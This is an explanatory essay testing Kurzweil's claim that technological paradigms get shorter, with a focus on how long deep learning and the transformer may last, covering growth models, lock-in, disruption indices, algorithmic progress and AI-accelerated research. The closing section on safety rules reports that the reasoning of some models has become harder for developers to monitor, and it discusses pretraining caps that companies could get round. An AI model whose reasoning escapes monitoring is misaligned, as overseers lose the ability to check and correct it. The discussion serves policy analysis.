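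The model's result also depends on its first assumption, that computing power is proportional to knowledge, which only data can test. Kurzweil considered this conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If every new piece of knowledge multiplied computing power by the same factor, the model would produce a hyperbola even with constant spending. If power rose less than proportionally with knowledge, growth without extra spending would be slower than exponential.

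Kurzweil's data were his 49 calculators and computers, and the formula he fitted to them is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve, the doubling time of computing power falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000. The growth rate takes 57 years to double, not ten. In the model, the growth rate doubles as often as spending on computation does, so if the model fit the curve, spending would have grown by only 1.2% a year during the twentieth century. Actual spending grew far faster, from a few tabulating machines to a worldwide industry. Extra money must therefore have sped up progress much less than the model assumes.

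The equations have no term for a paradigm, and Kurzweil's chain of S-curves is not part of the model. *V* would follow the same smooth curve whether one kind of hardware had lasted all century or fifty had followed one another. Calculating a paradigm's lifetime from the model requires an added assumption about how much improvement each approach can deliver. If every approach improved computing by the same multiple before running out, lifetimes would halve whenever the growth rate doubled, which happens every 57 years on Kurzweil's fitted curve.

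### Doing more with less

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen offers a related theory in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. He argues that competitors who can produce more with less effort tend to win, so efficiency keeps rising, a process he calls "ephemeralization" after the inventor Buckminster Fuller. Greater efficiency makes new ideas easier to develop and test, and frees time and energy for research. His most striking example is the speed of sending information. A letter on horseback carried about 0.03 bits per second, the telegraph about 3, a 1960s computer link about 300, and the best optical fibres billions.

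Heylighen borrowed his mathematics from a model of population and technology by Korotayev and colleagues. In this model, technology limits how many people the Earth can support, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. If population stays near its limit, more technology means more people, who make technology grow at a faster percentage rate. Population then grows hyperbolically, as it did until the early 1970s. Heylighen suggests that the feedback may have continued through healthier and better educated people instead of more people, but he concedes that such "human potential" is hard to measure.

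This model contains no paradigms either. Heylighen expects ever shorter S-curves on top of the long-run trend, but he takes the shortening from Kurzweil's book, not from his own equations. He also doubts that innovations arrive neatly one after another. A dominant approach may discourage people from exploring alternatives until it is exhausted, but many smaller innovations appear at the same time and spread at different speeds. He mentions that mobile phones spread much faster than the Web outside the United States, the opposite of their order in Kurzweil's American figures. Because of this variation, he expects the shorter curves to look almost random.

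### How quickly an approach uses up its room

The missing assumption can be written as a formula. If an approach improves at a steady rate until it reaches its limit, and then keeps its place until something better is ready,

lifetime = ln(best performance / starting performance) / growth rate + wait for a successor.

The ratio in brackets is the approach's room for improvement. Suppose there is room for a thousandfold gain and performance grows at a continuous rate of 35% a year, which doubles it about every two years. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, and dividing that by 0.35 gives about 20 years until the room is used up. The table shows how this time changes with the growth rate and the room for improvement, assuming no wait for a successor.

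| Room for improvement | Continuous growth rate | Lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 35% | 20 |
| 1,000-fold | 70% | 10 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 70% | 20 |
| 1,000-fold | 210% | 3.3 |

Doubling the growth rate halves the lifetime, but if the room is also squared, the lifetime stays the same. Lifetimes shrink only if growth rates rise proportionally faster than the logarithm of the room. The last row shows what would have to happen from 2000 to 2026 for the halving claim to hold if the room stays the same. Lifetimes would have to fall to a sixth, so a technology that used to double its performance every two years would have to double it every four months.

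In computing, the room for improvement has not stayed the same from one paradigm to the next. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing power doubled about six times in the thirteen years when vacuum tubes led, and almost 24 times between 1965 and 2000, when integrated circuits led. The growth rate was about 45% higher in the second period, but integrated circuits had so much more room to improve that they still lasted far longer.

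Engineers rarely know in advance how much further an approach can improve, as the failed forecasts about optical lithography showed, so the formula is more useful for explaining a lifetime afterwards than for predicting one.

Faster growth shortens an approach's lifetime less if the approach stays dominant while a successor is developed. Suppose an approach reaches its limits in 20 years and leads for another ten because nothing can replace it, so it lasts 30 years. Doubling the growth rate halves the first period but not the second, so the total falls to 20 years, a reduction of a third instead of a half. The wait might also shrink if researchers developed the successor faster, but that depends on different people solving different problems.

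### From two thousand years to twenty

Garrett (2026) used a version of this formula in *SETI's blind spot*, a paper about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He calculated how long another civilisation's technology would remain detectable from Earth before it became too advanced for our instruments to recognise. To do this, he divided the logarithm of a millionfold range of performance by an assumed growth rate. He considered that range a conservative estimate for a single paradigm before it becomes obsolete.

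| Garrett's scenario | Technology doubles every | Detectable for about |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, pre-industrial | 100 years | 2,000 years |
| Moderate, late twentieth century | 25 years | 500 years |
| Rapid, early AI era | 5 years | 100 years |
| Civilisation run by superintelligent AI | less than a year | under 20 years |

The lifetimes shrink because Garrett keeps the range of growth fixed at a millionfold while he raises the growth rate. Using a thousandfold range instead would halve every lifetime in the table, and a trillionfold range would double them. Garrett says the choice of range makes little difference, which is fair when the question is whether two civilisations in the galaxy overlap in time, but not when it is how long paradigms last.

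Garrett's own example from Earth doesn't fit his assumed values well. He dates the era of powerful analogue radio and television transmitters from about 1930 to 1990, before large numbers of weak digital devices replaced them. That era lasted 60 years, but the late twentieth-century row of his table gives 500. At one doubling every 25 years, technology would have improved only about fivefold in 60 years, far short of a millionfold. Either communications technology improved much faster than the table assumes, or it changed form long before it had used up its room for improvement.

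Garrett also lists reasons a technology might remain detectable for longer, including physical limits on growth, old infrastructure that is slow to replace, and societies that choose to stop developing.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Growth rates may not rise even when people have better tools and more money, because the remaining problems may be harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) separates growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each. It found research effort rising and productivity falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. In its best-known case, Moore's law, doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

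An 18-fold rise is slightly more than four doublings, so each researcher's contribution halved roughly once a decade. The growth rate of chip density did not rise. In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate is proportional to spending. If research staff had the effect that he gives to spending, 18 times as many researchers would have cut the doubling time from two years to about forty days. This comparison is loose, because Kurzweil's *N* is spending on computation, not research staff. But in the industry that inspired his theory, growing difficulty cancelled an 18-fold increase in research effort.

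The wider claim about ideas is disputed. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that American firms obtain more patents per unit of research and development than they used to. Firms that patent more become more productive, and that relationship has been fairly steady over four decades. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists other objections, including flaws in the measurements and the possibility that ideas have become cheaper to produce.

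However, patent counts are a doubtful measure of progress, and they do not change the Moore's law figure, which compares the number of researchers with a physical result. A forum post, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, reasonably reconciles falling productivity with the long history of acceleration. Ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and growth depends on which effect is stronger. Over the long run the second has usually been stronger, although growth has slowed in the past fifty years.

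Lifetimes could shrink even without any rise in productivity. If exhausting an approach always takes the same total research effort, it lasts fewer years as the number of researchers grows. With effort doubling every decade, lifetimes would eventually halve every decade, as Kurzweil claims. But a constant total is a strong assumption, and researchers put growing effort into the integrated circuit for decades without exhausting it.

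### Why a better technology may have to wait

A successor also has to persuade people to switch. The economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology can keep its lead because it already has one, and Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, explain his model. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. One kind naturally prefers A and the other prefers B, but each previous sale makes a technology more attractive to everyone, as when video shops stocked more VHS tapes because more people owned VHS recorders. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A if

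a + s × n(A) > b + s × n(B),

where *a* and *b* are the values this buyer places on the two technologies themselves, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier buyers, and *s* is the value that each of them adds.

Suppose buyers who prefer B value it at 10 and A at 6, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once A is more than 40 sales ahead, even people who prefer B buy A, and the lead keeps growing. When A is a thousand sales ahead, B has to be worth over 100 points more than A, before counting earlier buyers, to win a customer. In simulations with 20,000 buyers, the leader usually kept its position even after large changes in the strength of these effects. When a change did dislodge the leader, the whole market usually switched to the other technology.

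The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Its designers arranged the letters to stop the keys of mechanical typewriters from jamming, and the layout survived on computers, which don't have that problem. Economists disagree about how much users lose by keeping it. The example also shows that lock-in can preserve one part of a technology, in this case the typewriter's layout, while the rest is replaced.

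Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that a superior rival is not enough to break such a lock-in. A third force, such as a political decision, has to disturb the balance between the market and the technology. If they are right, the timing of a replacement depends partly on events unrelated to the rate of technical progress. Larger markets could even lengthen lifetimes, since the leader has more existing users. A successor can avoid much of this barrier if it works with what people already own, as ChatGPT did by running on existing phones and computers.

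Incumbents can also improve when a rival appears. In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow studied every firm in the carburettor industry over twenty years. Carburettors mix fuel and air in an engine, and fuel injection eventually replaced them. When fuel injection threatened carburettors, they improved in an unexpected burst, which Furr and Snow call a "last gasp". They argue that such a burst can give the incumbent false hope or defeat the challenger.

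A small burst can delay a takeover by many years. Suppose a challenger starts with a tenth of the incumbent's performance, but improves at a continuous 50% a year while the incumbent improves at 35%. It catches up after

ln(10) / (0.50 − 0.35) ≈ 15 years.

If the threat spurs the incumbent to raise its growth rate to 42%, the challenger needs 29 years to catch up. At 50%, the incumbent keeps its lead until it can improve no further. General acceleration does support Kurzweil's argument, because doubling both growth rates halves the catch-up time. But that time depends on the difference between the two rates, and an incumbent with more money and engineers may gain as much from better tools as its challenger does.

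### Do new ideas still make old ones obsolete?

If paradigm shifts were speeding up, one might expect more and more inventions to make earlier work obsolete. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, looked for such inventions in the citations of 25 million scientific papers and 3.9 million US patents. Their measure, the CD index, scores each later work +1 if it cites the paper or patent but not the sources it drew on, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the sources. The index is the average of these scores.

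If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only its sources, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced earlier models, scores 0.62. A Nobel-winning paper by Kohn and Sham that made existing theorems more useful scores −0.22.

The average disruptiveness score fell steeply. For papers in the physical sciences it went from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010, and for patents in computers and communications it went from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents each year stayed nearly constant while total output grew. That number is more relevant to Kurzweil's claim, because the frequency of shifts depends on how many occur, not on their share of all patents. If the rate of shifts had doubled every decade, there should have been about eight times as many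 highly disruptive patents in 2010 as in 1980. This evidence is indirect, though, because a single patent is much smaller than a paradigm.

In a critique published in *Nature* in August 2026, Vincent Holst and four colleagues argued that many of the apparently disruptive works score highly only because their references are missing from a database. A paper with no recorded sources gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, since no later paper can cite its sources too. *The Economist* reports that about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents in the original study had this score. When the critics checked samples of a hundred, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did contain references. Such errors are more common in older records, so they make the past look more disruptive than it was.

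According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, almost the entire decline disappears after correction. The critique's title makes the weaker claim that such errors "can partially drive" the decline. The critics do not claim that research has become more disruptive.

Park and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of the critique in a preprint, and *Nature* printed their reply alongside the published critique. In that preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) objected that the hundred papers came from a different database. Of the 48 that also appeared in the database they had used, 45 had their references recorded correctly. They also found that a fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, none of which would be expected to cite anything.

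They then ran the critics' own statistical model on the original data and still found a significant decline, of 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, stresses that the decline for papers equals the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. But that decline is less than a quarter of the fall first reported for the physical sciences. The comparison is inexact because the model also adjusts for changes in how people cite. Still, it suggests that both sides are partly right, and that disruptiveness fell by much less than the 2023 averages implied, especially for papers.

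The correction could also affect the finding that the number of highly disruptive works stayed constant. If missing references inflated the early counts, the true number may have risen over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that Macher and colleagues restored missing patent citations and then found rising disruption in several fields central to information technology. Longer reference lists also make a later paper more likely to cite both a new work and its sources, which lowers the index even if the research is just as original.

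Measures that don't use citations are therefore valuable. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote the paper, so it is not a neutral verdict on the dispute, and many of the studies use the same databases. But some use other evidence. One analysis of the text of US patents found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Two other studies used economic data, including the rate at which firms displace one another, and also found a decline.

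The exceptions tend to come from young or rapidly changing fields. One study in the inventory finds that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, but another finds that AI patents have become less disruptive over the past two decades.

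## What would shrinking lifetimes mean for how long an approach to AI lasts?

Studies disagree about whether new work in AI, as in some other fields, makes older work obsolete faster than it used to. AI's history is short enough to check directly by listing its regimes, the periods when one basic approach dominated research and results.

For several decades after researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, most of them built symbolic systems, which reason with logic and rules that people have written. Hao (2019) explains in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* that a useful system turned out to need far too many rules. Around 2000 the field moved to statistical learning, in which a program works out the rules from data. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by more than ten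 percentage points using deep learning, a kind of statistical learning based on neural networks with many layers. Other researchers soon switched to it.

| AI regime | In the lead, roughly | Years in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic AI | 1956–2000 | 44 |
| Statistical learning | 2000–2012 | 12 |
| Deep learning | 2012–present | 14 so far |

The second regime was much shorter than the first, but the third has already outlasted the second. If deep learning is counted as part of statistical learning, the record is 44 years of symbolic AI followed by 26 years, so far, of learning from data.

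Within deep learning, three later developments stand out. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to the others. From about 2020 companies pretrained ever larger transformers by having them predict the next word in huge collections of text. In 2024 OpenAI released models that it had also trained to reason, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Listed together, the starting dates are 1956, 2000, 2012, 2017, 2020 and 2024. The gaps are 44, 12, 5, 3 and 4 years, so AI seems to be changing its approach faster and faster.

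But the row's entries up to 2012 are whole approaches to AI, while the later ones are additions to deep learning that did not replace one another. A reasoning model, for example, is a transformer that its developers first pretrained on text and then trained with reinforcement learning, so it combines the approaches of 2017, 2020 and 2024. The fine-grained list therefore gives the gaps between milestones, and its last three approaches are all still in use.

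### A list from 2019

Hao counted words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of the preprint server arXiv up to November 2018. Words such as "logic" and "rule" became less common, while "data" and "network" became more common. Hao found three shifts, to machine learning around 2000, to neural networks after 2012, and to reinforcement learning after the success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo in 2015.

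The gaps between those shifts are twelve years and three years, so a reader in 2019 could have seen an acceleration too. But the newest entry on such a list is the hardest to judge, as it is with the great milestones of history. A list written today would probably have the transformer as the third shift, yet Hao's article does not mention it, although it had been public for 17 months when the sample ended.

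Hao also made a longer list of the dominant technique in each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end. Deep learning is still dominant almost seven years into the decade.

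The longer list shows no acceleration, but it could hardly have shown any, because it gives each decade one technique. Some of these periods of dominance are also doubtful, because Hao's own counts show Bayesian networks, support vector machines and several other methods competing steadily through the 1990s and 2000s.

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when most progress came from more computing power and data. The Decoder (2025) reports that he expects a return to research, because models need to learn more efficiently, as people do. His ages last eight and five years, give or take a few, but they describe how researchers made progress within the same basic approach, deep learning. Sutskever later added that scaling would keep bringing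 improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

### Eight and a half months

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a paradigm shift took only a few years. If that meant four, and the time has halved every decade since, an approach that takes over in 2026 should last about eight and a half months, and one that took over in 2017 should have lasted sixteen months. The transformer was introduced in 2017 and is now nine years old. Even if we count from 2019, by which time it had largely displaced older designs in language processing, it has lasted about six times as long as the claim implies.

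One long-lived technology does not refute the halving claim, because the claim is about averages, and we are looking at the transformer because it lasted. But if lifetimes were exponentially distributed with an average of sixteen months, only about one approach in a thousand would survive for nine years, and AI has not had a thousand approaches.

Another reply is that "transformer" has become a name for several paradigms. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists techniques in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 that earlier transformers lacked. They include splitting the network into hundreds of "experts", only a few of which process each word, compressing the model's short-term memory, and a new method of adjusting the network during training. These are substantial improvements to a design whose users share the same problems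 and methods, and Dosi called this kind of progress a trajectory. Counting each technique as a paradigm would also make the paradigms of 2001 much shorter than a few years.

The defender could instead use the fine list and say that a new stage now arrives every three or four years. That interval is still about five times as long as eight and a half months, and no shorter than Kurzweil's figure for 2001.

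A defender of the halving claim would do better to drop the idea that lifetimes are shrinking and argue that the claim was always about the overall speed of progress. Kurzweil himself, after all, expected the integrated circuit to last sixty years. The claim then fits recent AI much better, but it no longer predicts how soon a new approach will replace deep learning.

### Two shifts or four

Suppose an AI regime that begins now would last ten years on average. This is an assumption, chosen because it is close to the decades on Hao's list and to the twelve years of statistical learning. If lifetimes stay constant, twenty years should bring two shifts. If lifetimes halve smoothly every decade, the rate of shifts doubles every decade, and the expected number is

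∫₀²⁰ (1/10) × 2^(t/10) dt = 3 / ln 2 ≈ 4.3.

The table also gives the chance of seeing no shift at all, if shifts arrive at random at these rates.

| Period | Expected shifts, constant lifetimes | Expected shifts, halving lifetimes | Chance of none, constant | Chance of none, halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 | 0.6 | 61% | 55% |
| 10 years | 1.0 | 1.4 | 37% | 24% |
| 20 years | 2.0 | 4.3 | 14% | 1% |

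Over five years, it makes little difference whether lifetimes are constant or halving. For a plan that runs to 2031, it matters much more whether regimes now last ten years or five, because the shorter lifetime would double the expected number of shifts. Over twenty years, a constant lifetime of five years gives four shifts, almost the same as one that starts at ten years and keeps halving. The two would differ only in timing, because with halving, two thirds of the shifts fall in the second decade.

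Even twenty years of waiting might not show whether lifetimes are shrinking. If lifetimes stay constant at ten years, there is about a one-in-seven chance of four or more shifts in that time, and if they halve, there is about a one-in-five chance of two or fewer. A different rule assumes that a technology has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, which would mean another 14 years for deep learning and another nine for the transformer.

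### What one change of architecture was worth

A regime can also last while the work inside it speeds up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to separate the two for language models. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

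Researchers trained small transformers and removed one innovation at a time. Most of the innovations saved less than half the computation, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, which Schmidhuber helped invent in the 1990s. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, the researchers extrapolated it to the training budgets of 2023.

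| Source of efficiency gain | Factor | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between data and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

By these figures, one replacement brought more progress than everything that followed it. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress is punctuated, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

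The study extrapolates a long way from its largest transformer, which had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Even the extrapolated total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The study also stops in 2023, so it does not cover reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, examined progress within the transformer regime. They trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Patel and Han warn against dismissing the design improvements, because many of them made larger training runs possible.

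If a new architecture shows its full advantage only at large scale, a cheap experiment may not reveal it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a better algorithm could even perform worse in small tests. Researchers might then discard the transformer's successor before anyone had paid for a test large enough to recognise it. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives another reason AI research might narrow, the kind of lock-in that Brian Arthur described. Both would make an approach to AI last longer, and both get stronger as training runs get larger.

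### A steeper curve

In 2026 progress within the regime sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

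In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The contrast comes partly from how slow the earlier years were. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the research results accumulated over that time all at once in March 2026, with plenty of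 unused computing power to apply them to. If gw is right, the average over the whole period, roughly 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, is a better guide than either line.

Models kept improving while pretraining loss stayed flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The main source of OpenAI's gains had moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but in 2026 pretraining began to contribute heavily again. A claim made in 2025 that the pretraining era was over would have needed revising within months.

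This does not fit Sutskever's dates well, since OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved during most of his age of scaling and improved quickly once his new age of research began. He could reply that research caused the improvement, and gw's account of two years of accumulated work would support him. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the corresponding curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, and it also falls over time. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

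### When AI does the research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research. METR investigated how much this has sped up Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

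Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two or three times as fast. Algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally,

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments),

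and without extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra suggests that the figure may now be about ten, because the easier ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of posts begun in 2024, offers a competing explanation for the doubling. It points out that OpenAI's progress also doubled in speed once, in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 looks similar, so it may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, achieved later. In that case, a new method within the regime would explain both jumps.

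Whichever explanation is right, faster progress has an uncertain effect on how long deep learning lasts. If deep learning has a fixed amount of room left for improvement, progress at twice the speed uses it up in half the time. But AI researchers may find more room, as they seem to have done in pretraining. To replace deep learning, they would have to invent a different approach and show that it is better.

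The evidence on invention is weaker. Benchmark problems often differ from frontier work, and an agent may solve textbook or toy problems well but be unable to improve highly optimised frontier algorithms. It is also hard to infer research progress from the amount of code that agents write. Even a better frontier algorithm would be a much smaller advance than a new regime.

But agents are improving quickly. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, and that its coding agent contributed to insights about pretraining. The same article covers the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of advances like the one in mathematics could come in pretraining as soon as 2027. Those advances would fall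 within the present regime unless one of them replaced it.

Computing power could hold back both kinds of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Suppose automated researchers raise *A* to 1,000 overnight. In the usual model, in which C = A × T, capability would rise a hundredfold. Here it stays at 100 until someone builds more computing power. The paper also suggests a way out. Perhaps researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale only because they expected to have ever more computing power, and would have found others if they had not.

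In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this obstacle is probably small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do not grow enough in that time to inflate the measurements much. But he is discussing how fast capabilities could rise, not how long an approach lasts. If a new architecture needs a very large training run to show its advantage, a company would still have to choose between that run and one for the next version of the old architecture.

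### Forecasts and limits built on today's methods

Many AI forecasts assume that efficiency will keep rising smoothly. Gundlach and colleagues argue that such forecasts, including the scenario *AI 2027*, need correcting. Suppose a company trains a series of transformers with more computing power each year, all using the "experts" technique. Its algorithms improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they don't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the technique always saves half the computation. A forecaster who extends the first trend may be predicting gains that the company has already had. On this view, limits on computing power would slow algorithmic progress too.

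Even if the present regime lasts, change could be fast. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and the calculation does not require a successor to deep learning. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about compounding. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself.

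For safety rules, changes in training methods within deep learning can matter more than how long deep learning itself lasts. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out the second stage of training. By Lorica's account, Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still consider such a limit useful as one part of a wider set of measures.

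Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among models with published weights, capabilities at a fixed level of loss rose about half as fast as at the frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. In 2023, before reasoning models, such a cap might have seemed to cover nearly all progress.

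Regulations that rely on the scale of pretraining have a similar weakness, because companies can improve their models in other ways. Regulators would also have to watch data, new algorithms and the computing power models use when they run.

Other safety methods depend on how current models reason. Developers can check a reasoning model partly by reading the steps it writes out before answering. Huxiu reports that some of this reasoning has become harder to monitor in OpenAI's Astra models. These models still use deep learning, so a safety method can stop working long before anything replaces deep learning.
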